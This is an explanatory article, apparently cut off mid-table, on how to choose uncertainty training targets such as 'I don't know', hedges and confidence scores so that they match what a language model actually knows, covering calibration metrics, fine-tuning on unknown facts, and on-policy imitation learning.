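# Keeping Uncertainty Training Targets Matched to What a Language Model Knows

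## What is an uncertainty target, and when does it match what a model knows?

Large language models write fluent answers even when they are wrong, so developers train them to signal doubt by replying "I don't know", hedging with a word such as "probably", or attaching a number such as "Confidence: 0.7". An uncertainty target is the signal that training pushes a model to produce for a given question. It is harder to choose than an ordinary training answer because it depends on what the model knows. Any model asked for Australia's capital should answer "Canberra", but "I don't know" is a right reply only if the model doesn't know. One model may know what another does not, and a model may learn the answer during training.

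### How a model answers, and how training changes it

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a question x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer y is the product of these steps:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives each situation a set of probabilities over actions. Here the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. A computer samples an answer from the policy by drawing each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get a correct answer one time and a wrong answer the next. One complete answer sampled this way is called a rollout. A setting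 called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 1 the computer samples from the model's own probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most likely token.

Models first learn from a very large body of text, then go through further training that shapes their behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to make the responses in a set of question-response pairs more probable; *Select and Improve* (2026) formulates this as maximising the sum of log π(y | x) over the pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model instead samples its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Distillation trains a student model on the output of a teacher model. In the stricter version described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, not only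 its final text.

Zhao and colleagues sort all such methods by where the training text comes from. Learning is on-policy if the current model sampled the text, and off-policy if the text came from a person, another model or an older version of the same model. Any of these methods can include an uncertainty target, as the wording of a response, a term in the reward or part of the teacher's output.

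### Abstaining, hedging and giving a number

Abstention means declining to answer because the answer is unknown or cannot be determined. It excludes safety refusals. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test built from 20 datasets, uses a wider definition that includes caveats and partial answers. A hedge keeps the answer but weakens the claim. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected hedging expressions with confidence scores from human annotators and built a tool that converts a hedge into a number. Verbalized confidence is a confidence score written in the output itself. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) split each output into an answer segment and a confidence segment, from which a program reads a value between 0 and 1.

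A model that handles one of these formats well may handle another badly. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 450 short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and the question is whether it is in the blue one. On puzzles like this, which the evidence does not settle, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it had to complete a sentence with a word like "is" or "might", in 27% when it could write "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5, with only a 5 counting as certain. Amplifying 20 internal features that drive words like "might" turned 30 of 82 wrong commitments into "I don't know", but brought only 1 of 241 overconfident scores below 5. The percentages may well differ for other models, since the study tested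 a single small model with its reasoning mode switched off.

### Knowledge as a success rate

What a model "knows" is awkward to define from the inside. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, point out that developers seldom disclose their training data, and that models often fail to use facts which the data did contain. They look at behaviour instead: can this model answer this question correctly? The success rate makes that precise. It is the probability that an answer a, sampled from the current model without extra help, is correct:

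μ(x) = P(a is correct), where a is drawn from π(· | x)

Zhang and colleagues use this definition. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had earlier used the same quantity in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, calling it "ground truth P(IK)", where IK stands for "I know". Developers estimate it by sampling several answers and grading them. It is specific to one checkpoint (a saved state of the model) and changes as training continues. It also depends on the temperature, the wording of the prompt and the strictness of the grader.

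Suppose we ask two models which dwarf is a main character in *The Lord of the Rings* (Gimli) and sample ten answers from each. Model A gets seven right and Model B gets one right. We treat these fractions as the models' true success rates.

| Uncertainty target | Model A, success rate 0.7 | Model B, success rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm certain" | Too strong: three answers in ten are wrong | Far too strong: nine answers in ten are wrong |
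| "About 70%" | Fits | Too strong by 60 percentage points |
| "I don't know" | Withholds an answer that is usually right | Fits, at the price of one right answer in ten |

False confidence is answering, or sounding sure, when the model's success rate does not justify it. False ignorance is abstaining or hedging on a question the model could have answered correctly. Giving both models the same label causes one of these errors. The label "about 70%" teaches Model B false confidence, and "I don't know" teaches Model A false ignorance.

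Yang, Chern and colleagues measure both errors after training. Among the questions that the model failed before training and still does not answer correctly, their prudence score is the share that it now declines. Their over-conservativeness score is the share of formerly correct answers that have become "I don't know". Both scores use the model's answers before training to judge what it knows, so they are reliable only to the extent that training did not change its knowledge.

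Whether a model should abstain also depends on the penalty for a mistake. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points and an abstention scores zero. Answering then earns μ − λ(1 − μ) on average, which is positive only if μ is greater than λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 the cut-off is 0.5, so Model A should answer and Model B should abstain. At λ = 3 the cut-off is 0.75 and both should abstain, although Model A's knowledge has not changed. "About 70%" is accurate in both cases and leaves the decision to the reader. Models do not reliably make that decision themselves. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that as the penalty for wrong answers rose, models' stated confidence and its calibration stayed stable, but the models failed to abstain when they should have. Training a model to state good probabilities therefore does not guarantee that it will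 abstain when it should.

Where to draw the line between known and unknown questions is a similar choice. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers per question and, in their main setting, counted a question as known only if all ten were correct. By that rule, even Model A does not know about Gimli. Yang, Chern and colleagues use the same question to illustrate one of their methods, with 3 of 10 answers correct. They treat the question as known, and their target is "I'm not completely sure about this, but", followed by the right name. Calling a question "known" is therefore not very informative without the checkpoint and the threshold.

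### Confidence in a question and confidence in an answer

A stated confidence of 70% can mean two things. Question-level confidence is P(correct | x), the chance that the model will answer question x correctly, and it should equal the model's success rate on x. Answer-level confidence is P(correct | x, a), the chance that a particular answer a is correct. Kadavath and colleagues call the first P(IK) and the second P(True).

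Suppose Model A answers "Gimli" in seven of ten samples and "Thorin" in the other three. The question-level value is 0.7 whichever name the model gives, while the ideal answer-level value is 1 for "Gimli" and 0 for "Thorin". *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves the general case. No real model separates its right and wrong answers that well, but an answer can contain evidence that the question doesn't, such as an arithmetic mistake.

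The number's position in the text does not determine which kind it is. Zhang and colleagues train the confidence towards μ(x), even though they place it after the answer, where a reader will take it as a judgment of that answer. Under that target, Model A should write "Thorin, confidence 0.7".

One graded answer is also a poor estimate of the success rate. Yang, Wu and colleagues sampled many answers from Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, to trivia questions from TriviaQA. Among questions where a given sampled answer was wrong, the success rates spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, and the same was true among questions where it was right.

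### Scoring stated confidence

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses. It is computed by sorting answers into bins by stated confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average of (c − r)², where c is the stated confidence and r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

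Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states a confidence of 0.9 on five of them and gets three right, then states 0.3 on the other five and gets one right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the ECE is (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2. The squared errors add up to 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 for the first five answers and 1 × 0.49 + 4 × 0.09 = 0.85 for the rest, so the Brier score is 2.5/10 = 0.25.

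The Brier score has a property that makes it useful for training. If a model with success rate μ states c, its expected score is

μ(1 − c)² + (1 − μ)c² = (c − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The second term does not depend on c, so the best value to state is c = μ. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if it rewards honest reporting in this way. ECE is not a proper scoring rule. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model has a calibration error of exactly zero if it states its overall accuracy every time.

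A model's stated confidence can therefore match its accuracy on average without matching its success rate on any one question. Suppose two models each answer ten questions, get seven right and always state 0.7. The first has a success rate of 0.7 on each question, while the second always gets the same seven right and the other three wrong.

| Measure | Success rate 0.7 on all ten | Success rate 1 on seven, 0 on three |
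|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score against one sampled answer per question | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Average squared gap between confidence and success rate | 0 | 0.21 |

The first model has perfect question-level targets. The second shows false ignorance on seven questions and false confidence on three. ECE and the ordinary Brier score don't distinguish the two models. Only the measure in the last row does, and it requires repeated samples of each question. Yang, Wu and colleagues propose this measure and prove that it equals the expected ordinary Brier score minus the average of μ(1 − μ), the part that comes from random sampling.

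They also used it to test what models state without special training. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen3-8B scored 0.467, worse than the 0.311 expected from random numbers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that it mostly solves, it scored 0.046, better than the 0.314 expected from random numbers.

Real systems show the averaging problem too. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), one self-reported score tied for the lowest ECE among the methods tested, at 0.07, but its Brier score of 0.16 was no better than that of a constant guess at the average accuracy. The score carried almost no information about which answers were right. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and computed a confidence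 from the consistency of its answers. Confidence tracked accuracy closely overall and for Americans and French people taken separately, but it was badly off for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

### Missing knowledge and missing premises

Gimli's name exists, and some model can supply it, but no one can answer certain other questions as asked. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give the dog, without mentioning its weight. No training can teach a model that weight, so the success rate for a definite dose is zero at every checkpoint, and the right response for every model is to ask for the weight. Anyone can write that target, and it stays right as long as the question doesn't change, whereas "I don't know" in response to a question about an obscure author may be right for one checkpoint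 and wrong for the next.

*AbstentionBench* separates several such cases. Some questions have no agreed answer even with all the details filled in. Some lack context, as with the dog, and some rest on a false premise. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?", where a good response may correct the premise and then answer the corrected question. Questions about events after a model's training data ends look similar, but they are cases of missing knowledge, because the answer exists and a newer model may have it. The pencil puzzles, by contrast, lack a premise, so the error rates that Mazzaccara and colleagues report measure how badly a model expresses doubt that is plain from the text, not how well it judges its own memory.

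Being good at one kind of abstention does not guarantee being good at the other. Kirichenko and colleagues made answerable math and science problems unanswerable by deleting the text before the final question. Across the whole benchmark, two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. They often invented the missing context and gave a definite answer, even when their written reasoning included doubts. These models date from 2024 and 2025. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models fail to abstain on problems with no solution, despite having internal signs that there is none. The target for a missing premise is therefore easy to write, but it is hard to get the model to act on it. If the model may lack the knowledge to answer, someone has to measure what it knows before the right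 target is clear.

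## Why do answers written by others teach a model to bluff or to plead ignorance?

Most fine-tuning data comes from a demonstrator other than the model in training, usually a paid annotator or a stronger model. Supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrator's responses is called behaviour cloning. The demonstrator answers the questions it can and says "I don't know" to the rest. The model learns to answer and decline the same questions, although its own knowledge has different gaps.

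### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead developer of ChatGPT, explained the problem in a public lecture at Berkeley on April 19, 2023, which Berkeley News covered in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that reads from this graph and writes an answer. Suppose a training example pairs a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "sci-fi". That fact is already in the graph, so the model only learns to report it. Now suppose another example pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo", but the film wasn't in the model's earlier training data. The answer is correct, but the model can't read it from the graph. It can instead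 learn to make up a plausible title when asked for one, and do the same with other questions.

In the same month, Goldberg (2023) worked through the argument in writing in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. He limits it to questions that draw on the model's own knowledge, not tasks such as summarising a given text or writing a story. If the model is trained on an answer it doesn't know, it may only memorise that question and answer, which is harmless but of little use. Or it may generalise, as developers want it to, and learn to make things up. Goldberg thinks the argument "provably holds", but experiments are needed to determine how much a model memorises and how much it generalises.

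The opposite error occurs when the demonstrator writes "I don't know" about something the model does know. The four possible cases are:

| | Model knows the answer | Model does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| **Demonstrator knows it** | The label is the answer, and the model learns to report what it knows | The label is the answer, and the model learns false confidence |
| **Demonstrator does not know it** | The label is "I don't know", and the model learns false ignorance | The label is "I don't know", which happens to fit |

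An annotator who writes training answers can't tell which of them the model already knows, and neither can a stronger model that writes the training data. Goldberg expected that a public model trained on the outputs of GPT models would make up answers to questions that only GPT could answer, and might decline questions that it could answer but GPT could not. Schulman saw the same problem in recipes like that of Alpaca, a model trained on data that another model had written, and he predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to hallucinate more often.

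### Copying someone else's rate of doubt

Leo Gao had argued in 2021 that behaviour cloning is miscalibrated, for a reason that applies to more than questions of fact. Let h stand for something that the demonstrator knows and the model does not. The model sees only the question x and the response y, so the best it can do is match the demonstrator's responses averaged over everything h might be:

P(y | x) = Σₕ P(h | x) · P(y | x, h)

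Sampling from this average is the same as guessing a value of h and then responding like someone who knows that value is true, so even a perfect imitator bluffs. When asked about the Han Solo film, it may spread its probability sensibly over several titles, but it then picks one and states it as flatly as a person who has seen the film. Gao's argument also applies to decisions about when to get help. If a demonstrator is good at mental arithmetic and rarely uses a calculator, a model that is bad at it learns to use one just as rarely. Imitation learning researchers have since formally studied experts who know more than their imitators.

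In a made-up example, a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions. The demonstrator's knowledge gaps are unrelated to the model's, and nothing in a question indicates whether the demonstrator knew the answer. The model then learns to say "I don't know" at the demonstrator's overall rate, whether or not it knows the answer itself.

| What the model does | Demonstrator knows 90 of 100 | Demonstrator knows 20 of 100 |
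|---|---|---|
| Answers a question it knows | 36 | 8 |
| Withholds an answer it knows | 4 | 32 |
| Makes up an answer | 54 | 12 |
| Abstains when it does not know | 6 | 48 |

A well-informed demonstrator mostly teaches a model to bluff, and a poorly informed one mostly teaches it to withhold answers, but each teaches some of both. Real demonstrators probably do less damage than these two, because facts that are obscure to one reader of the internet tend to be obscure to others, and a model can learn to recognise obscure subjects.

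### What unknown facts do to a model

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the best-known test of the conjecture. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?". To find out what the model knew before fine-tuning, they put each question to it with ten different sets of four worked examples. Each time they took one answer at temperature 0 and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. They sorted the questions into four categories:

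| Category | Rule | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The temperature-0 answer is always right | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The temperature-0 answer is sometimes right | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | The temperature-0 answer is never right, but some random sample is | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is right | 36% |

Under this generous definition of knowledge, a question counts as known if at least one answer out of 170 is right, whereas Cheng and colleagues required ten out of ten.

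The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with the true answers as labels, and varied the share of Unknown questions. The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the others. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of them, and leaving them out made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and the more Unknown questions a set contained, the worse the model did on new questions. A straight-line fit describes the relation well (R² = 0.86):

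accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown examples learned / all examples)

The damage also reached question types not in the training data. Learning the locations of unfamiliar places made the model worse at saying who founded a company, though the penalty there was smaller (3.0 instead of 8.3). Gekhman and colleagues took this spread as a sign that the model was learning a general habit of answering without any basis in its knowledge.

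However, their experiment detected the loss of answers that the models used to get right, which doesn't directly test Schulman's prediction that a model would make up answers it never had. The models answered every question, so an unknown question counted as wrong however the model behaved. Among models trained only on Unknown questions, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions was 95.6% when training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes. A habit of bluffing might cause that drop, but so might forgetting, and Gekhman and colleagues state that they did not separate the two.

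### Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know"

The same researchers also took a training set that was half Known and half Unknown and replaced every Unknown answer with "I don't know". The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the last two are calculated from them by multiplication.

| Label on Unknown questions | Training stopped | Answered | Accuracy when answering | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
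|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Early | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| True answer | At convergence | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| "I don't know" | Early | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |
| "I don't know" | At convergence | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% | 21.2% |

Accuracy fell by 4.2 points during training when the labels were the true answers, but stayed at 61.8% when they were "I don't know". The "I don't know" labels also removed more than half of the wrong answers, while the share of questions the model answered fell by about three points.

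The "I don't know" labels also led the model to decline questions that it could have answered. With early stopping, the relabelled model got 36.3% of all questions right, against 43.0% for the model trained on true answers. About a third of the test questions were Unknown, but the model declined 41% of them when training stopped early and 44% at convergence. The original model had therefore correctly answered, at least once, some of the questions that the relabelled model declined. These made up at least 8% of all test questions with early stopping and 11% at convergence. Many may have been WeaklyKnown questions, where declining is reasonable. But the original model had got every training question marked "I don't know" wrong in all 170 attempts, and the relabelled model still declined questions outside that group. Labels that match what the model knows about each training question therefore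 do not guarantee that it will decline the right new questions.

### Bluffing as an imitation of the training labels

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at what models do on questions they can't answer. This is much closer to what Schulman was talking about. Their hypothesis starts from the fact that a model has no useful associations to draw on for an unfamiliar training question. The easiest way for it to reduce its training loss L on such questions is to learn a single blind guess that does well across all of them:

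P_unf = argmin over P of Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar training examples

Here sᵢ is the label or reward attached to example i, and P_unf is a single distribution over responses that doesn't depend on the question. The hypothesis is that the model falls back on P_unf whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. In one training set, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the familiar questions were still spread evenly, but the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both trained models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second model's approached half B and half C, matching the answers to the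 unfamiliar questions in its training set.

Their experiment on TriviaQA is the most informative one for uncertainty targets. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by sampling 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counting the wrong ones, and then trained three models:

| "I don't know" labels go to | What the model does as questions become less familiar |
|---|---|
| No questions | Gives more and more wrong answers |
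| The unfamiliar questions | Says "I don't know" more and more often |
| The same number of questions, chosen at random | Says "I don't know" about as often as before |

The random labels are like answers from a demonstrator whose gaps in knowledge are unrelated to the model's, as in the example of 100 questions above. The model trained on them saw as many "I don't know" responses as the second model, but it didn't learn when to use them. Examples of humility therefore need to be added specifically to questions that the model being trained can't answer.

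Schulman and Goldberg both looked to reinforcement learning as a remedy because it grades the model's own answers. Schulman planned to use behaviour cloning to teach the model how to express doubt, and reinforcement learning to teach it when. Whether this works depends on the reward, since a badly chosen one can teach bluffing without any demonstrator. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost it 3 points, but increasingly abstained when there was no penalty for doing so.

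The experiments tested short answers, mainly from one 2023 model, with a further check on Mistral 7B. They still show cause and effect, because the models differed only in how the unfamiliar examples were treated.

### Forgetting through interference

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), which shares a researcher with the 2024 study, separates bluffing from forgetting. The team repeated the 2024 experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, newer open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and found that the original result held. They trained the models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions and tested them on other HighlyKnown ones. In the smallest model, accuracy on the test questions peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall when they left those facts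 out of the training.

To find the cause, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had names put together from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the damage comes from learning to state things without knowing them, both kinds should do equal harm, since the model knows neither. They did not:

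| New places | Similarity to real cities inside the model (cosine) | Loss of accuracy on known facts after 10,000 new places |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like inventions | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

When the model was trained on a million new places, scores fell by 39 points if the places had invented names that resembled real ones, and by no more than 4 if they had codes. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference is a main cause. The model stores similar names in similar ways, so an update that teaches it that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it slightly more likely to place Milan there.

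They also prevented most of the loss without changing any labels. After one pass through the known questions, they saved a copy of the model, and for the rest of training they penalised the model when its output probabilities drifted from the copy's. It learned the new facts almost as well as without the penalty, but lost only about 2 points on the old ones. This should not have worked if answering unknown questions in itself destroyed the old answers.

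The finding weakens the usual reading of the 2024 experiment but leaves most of Schulman's argument intact. Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy on facts the model had known, not whether it became more likely to invent answers when it had never known the fact. The random codes may also be a weaker test of bluffing than they look, because a model could learn to make up countries for codes without doing the same for ordinary place names. On present evidence, answers written by others do harm in two ways. They teach the model to respond to unknown questions as the demonstrator did, and they can overwrite facts it already had. Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know" deals with the first and, judging by the steady 61.8%, seems to help with the second, probably because the model no longer has to store new facts.

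The second kind of harm may be smaller in ordinary fine-tuning. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the smallest model on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction data, its accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below where it started.

### How much hallucination comes from mismatched demonstrators?

Schulman predicts the direction of the error but not its size, and his argument doesn't show that mismatched demonstrators are the main reason models hallucinate. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (Wee, 2024) is the most direct test of his prediction about copied outputs. A small model fine-tuned on a larger model's data gave more wrong answers on new questions than models fine-tuned on data that the small model had written itself. Wee takes this as confirmation, but text from a larger model may differ in length, style and difficulty as well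 as in the facts it contains, so we can't attribute the whole gap to knowledge.

Two other findings, both described by Gekhman and colleagues, agree with the prediction. Ghosal and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on well-known facts were more accurate than models fine-tuned on obscure ones. Lin and colleagues had a model write its own fine-tuning data, either from memory or with retrieved documents. The model trained on the data written with documents was less factual, even though that data should have contained fewer mistakes. The truth of the labels alone does not easily explain this result, but it makes sense if labels must also match what the model knows.

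Models also hallucinate without a demonstrator. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) followed models as they learned facts about a set of individuals, and found that overconfident wrong predictions appeared at the same time as the knowledge, before any fine-tuning. Better fine-tuning labels therefore can't be the whole solution. Another possible cause is over-generalisation. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Sun and colleagues found that once a model has learned a new fact, the words of the answer become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

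One commenter on Goldberg's post objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT study, the models trained only on demonstrations hallucinated less than both the base models and the models that went on to reinforcement learning. Another replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning was small and held only for the largest model. Either way, demonstrations can teach some bluffing and still reduce hallucination overall, for example by also teaching a model to answer the question it was asked. Another commenter doubted that the argument applies when fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights, since the model might then learn the new fact. The experiments on PaLM 2-S partly address this doubt, because the model did learn the new facts, but it learned them slowly and lost old ones.

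Developers have acted on this argument without an estimate of how much of the problem it explains. Gekhman and colleagues report that Llama 3's developers aligned their fine-tuning examples with what the model had learned in pretraining. Matching "I don't know" answers to a model's knowledge takes more work because, as *KARL* (2026) points out, developers have to probe each model extensively and can't easily reuse its labels for another.

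## What do results on on-policy imitation learning show about uncertainty labels?

Roboticists dealt with mismatches between demonstrator and learner before chatbot developers did. A self-driving car that learns from a human driver imitates someone who sees more of the road, and it soon gets into situations the driver never demonstrated. The standard remedy is on-policy imitation learning, in which the learner acts and the expert then labels the situations it reached. Proofs about this method explain part of what goes wrong with uncertainty targets. But the standard method assumes that the right label for a situation is the same for every learner, and whether "I don't know" is the right label depends on what the learner knows.

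### How errors compound

In behaviour cloning, the learner trains to predict the action an expert took in each recorded state. For a language model, the action is the next token and the state is the text so far. Once the learner acts alone, its own actions determine which states come next, and these may not resemble its training data.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the resulting bound. Let T be the number of steps in the task and J the expected total cost of a policy, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, measured in the states that the expert visits. Then

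J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The T² factor comes from multiplying the number of steps where the first mistake can happen by the number of steps it can affect. The learner can make its first mistake at any of T steps, with probability about ε at each. After that mistake, it may be in a state the expert never visited, and it may go wrong at every remaining step.

The bound is tight, since mistakes do accumulate this fast in some tasks. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. In training it always sees the correct previous item, but at test time it sees its own output, so one error leads to more. At ε = 0.01, the formula gives 0.52 expected mistakes over 10 steps and 1.86 over 20, about 3.6 times as many. If each error affected only its own step, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

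### DAgger

The same researchers proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first learner trains on the recorded states and actions.
2. The current learner performs the task, and a program records the states it visits.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action it would have taken there.
4. The new pairs join the pairs from all earlier rounds.
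5. A new learner trains on the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.

After N rounds, the developer keeps whichever learner did best in validation. In the early rounds, the expert may also take some of the actions in step 2, because a poor learner can reach states that a better one never would.

For a suitable number of rounds, roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the learners satisfies

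J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + O(1)

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. ε_N is the average error of the best single policy on the states from all N rounds, and O(1) is a constant that doesn't grow with T. If the expert can recover quickly from a mistake, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T, but if a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T and the cost can again grow in proportion to T².

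The guarantee also requires that the same expert be available throughout to label any state the learner reaches. The loss must be bounded and strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss usually isn't strongly convex. This version of the theorem also assumes unlimited sample runs in each round. ε_N is small only if some policy available to the learner can imitate the expert well.

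*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) makes the same comparison for language-model agents, which take many actions in a row. If we treat the whole reply to a short factual question as one action, however, then T = 1 and the question is the only state. The learner doesn't influence which questions people ask, so DAgger would collect the same data as behaviour cloning. Any benefit from labelling the learner's own states can only come from longer outputs, where early text affects what follows.

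### A guess that becomes evidence

In longer outputs, a better-informed expert also causes a less obvious problem. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, where the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows which box has the prize always opens that one. A model learns from recordings of the expert that leave out what the expert was told.

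The model works well as a predictor. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. If the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there, because the expert is never wrong.

Now the model has to choose a box with no information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it then updates its beliefs in the same way as before, it concludes that the prize must be in box 1 because that box was opened, and it would have concluded the same about box 2 if it had picked that one.

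| Who opened box 1 | How the model treats the choice | Probability it gives to a prize in box 1 | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert | As the expert's | 1 | 1 |
| The model, at random | As the expert's | 1 | 1/2 |
| The model, at random | As its own | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Ortega and colleagues call the error in the second row self-delusion. Let θ be the location of the prize, a the choice of box and o what the model observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are

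P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a), from the study of causation, marks an action that someone chose without knowing θ. The calculations for an expert's action and for do(a) differ only in the term P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen a if the prize were at θ. The calculation must include this term when the expert chose a and omit it when the model did, because a model's own action can teach it about θ only through the action's effects.

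This can happen even if the expert is imperfect. If the expert opened the right box 90% of the time, the model would assign a 90% probability to its own random choice being right.

Something similar could happen when a language model writes a confidence score after an answer. Suppose it has guessed the title of a film. In its training texts, people who stated a title flatly usually knew it, so a stated title suggests that the writer was well informed. A model that treats its own guess the same way will state too high a confidence. This extrapolates from the two-box example, which can't show how large the effect is in real models. The problem disappears if the input already reveals the hidden fact, because the choice then adds no information about it.

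### Five arms and 2,000 steps

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested a learner that gets feedback it could use to correct itself. Their task, adapted from Ortega and colleagues, is a slot machine with five arms. One arm is correct in each episode, and only the expert knows which. The expert usually pulls that arm but sometimes another. After each pull, the learner sees a plus or a minus, which is wrong with some fixed probability.

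Both kinds of learner remember all earlier pulls and signals. They estimate which arm is correct and then act as the expert would. Let c be the correct arm, πᴱ(aᵢ | c) the probability that the expert would make pull aᵢ if c were correct, and P(oᵢ | c, aᵢ) the probability of the signal that followed. In this task, the two estimates reduce to

off-policy: p(c | history) ∝ p(c) · ∏ᵢ πᴱ(aᵢ | c) · P(oᵢ | c, aᵢ)

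on-policy: p(c | history) ∝ p(c) · ∏ᵢ P(oᵢ | c, aᵢ)

The expert's action probability is again the term that differs. The off-policy learner treats its own earlier pulls as if the expert had made them.

For example, suppose the expert pulls the correct arm 90% of the time and each of the other four arms 2.5% of the time. The signal is wrong 20% of the time. The learner pulls an arm at random and gets a minus.

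| Learner | Weight on the arm it pulled | Weight on each other arm | Belief that the pulled arm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Off-policy | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.02 | 69% |
| On-policy | 0.2 | 0.8 | 6% |

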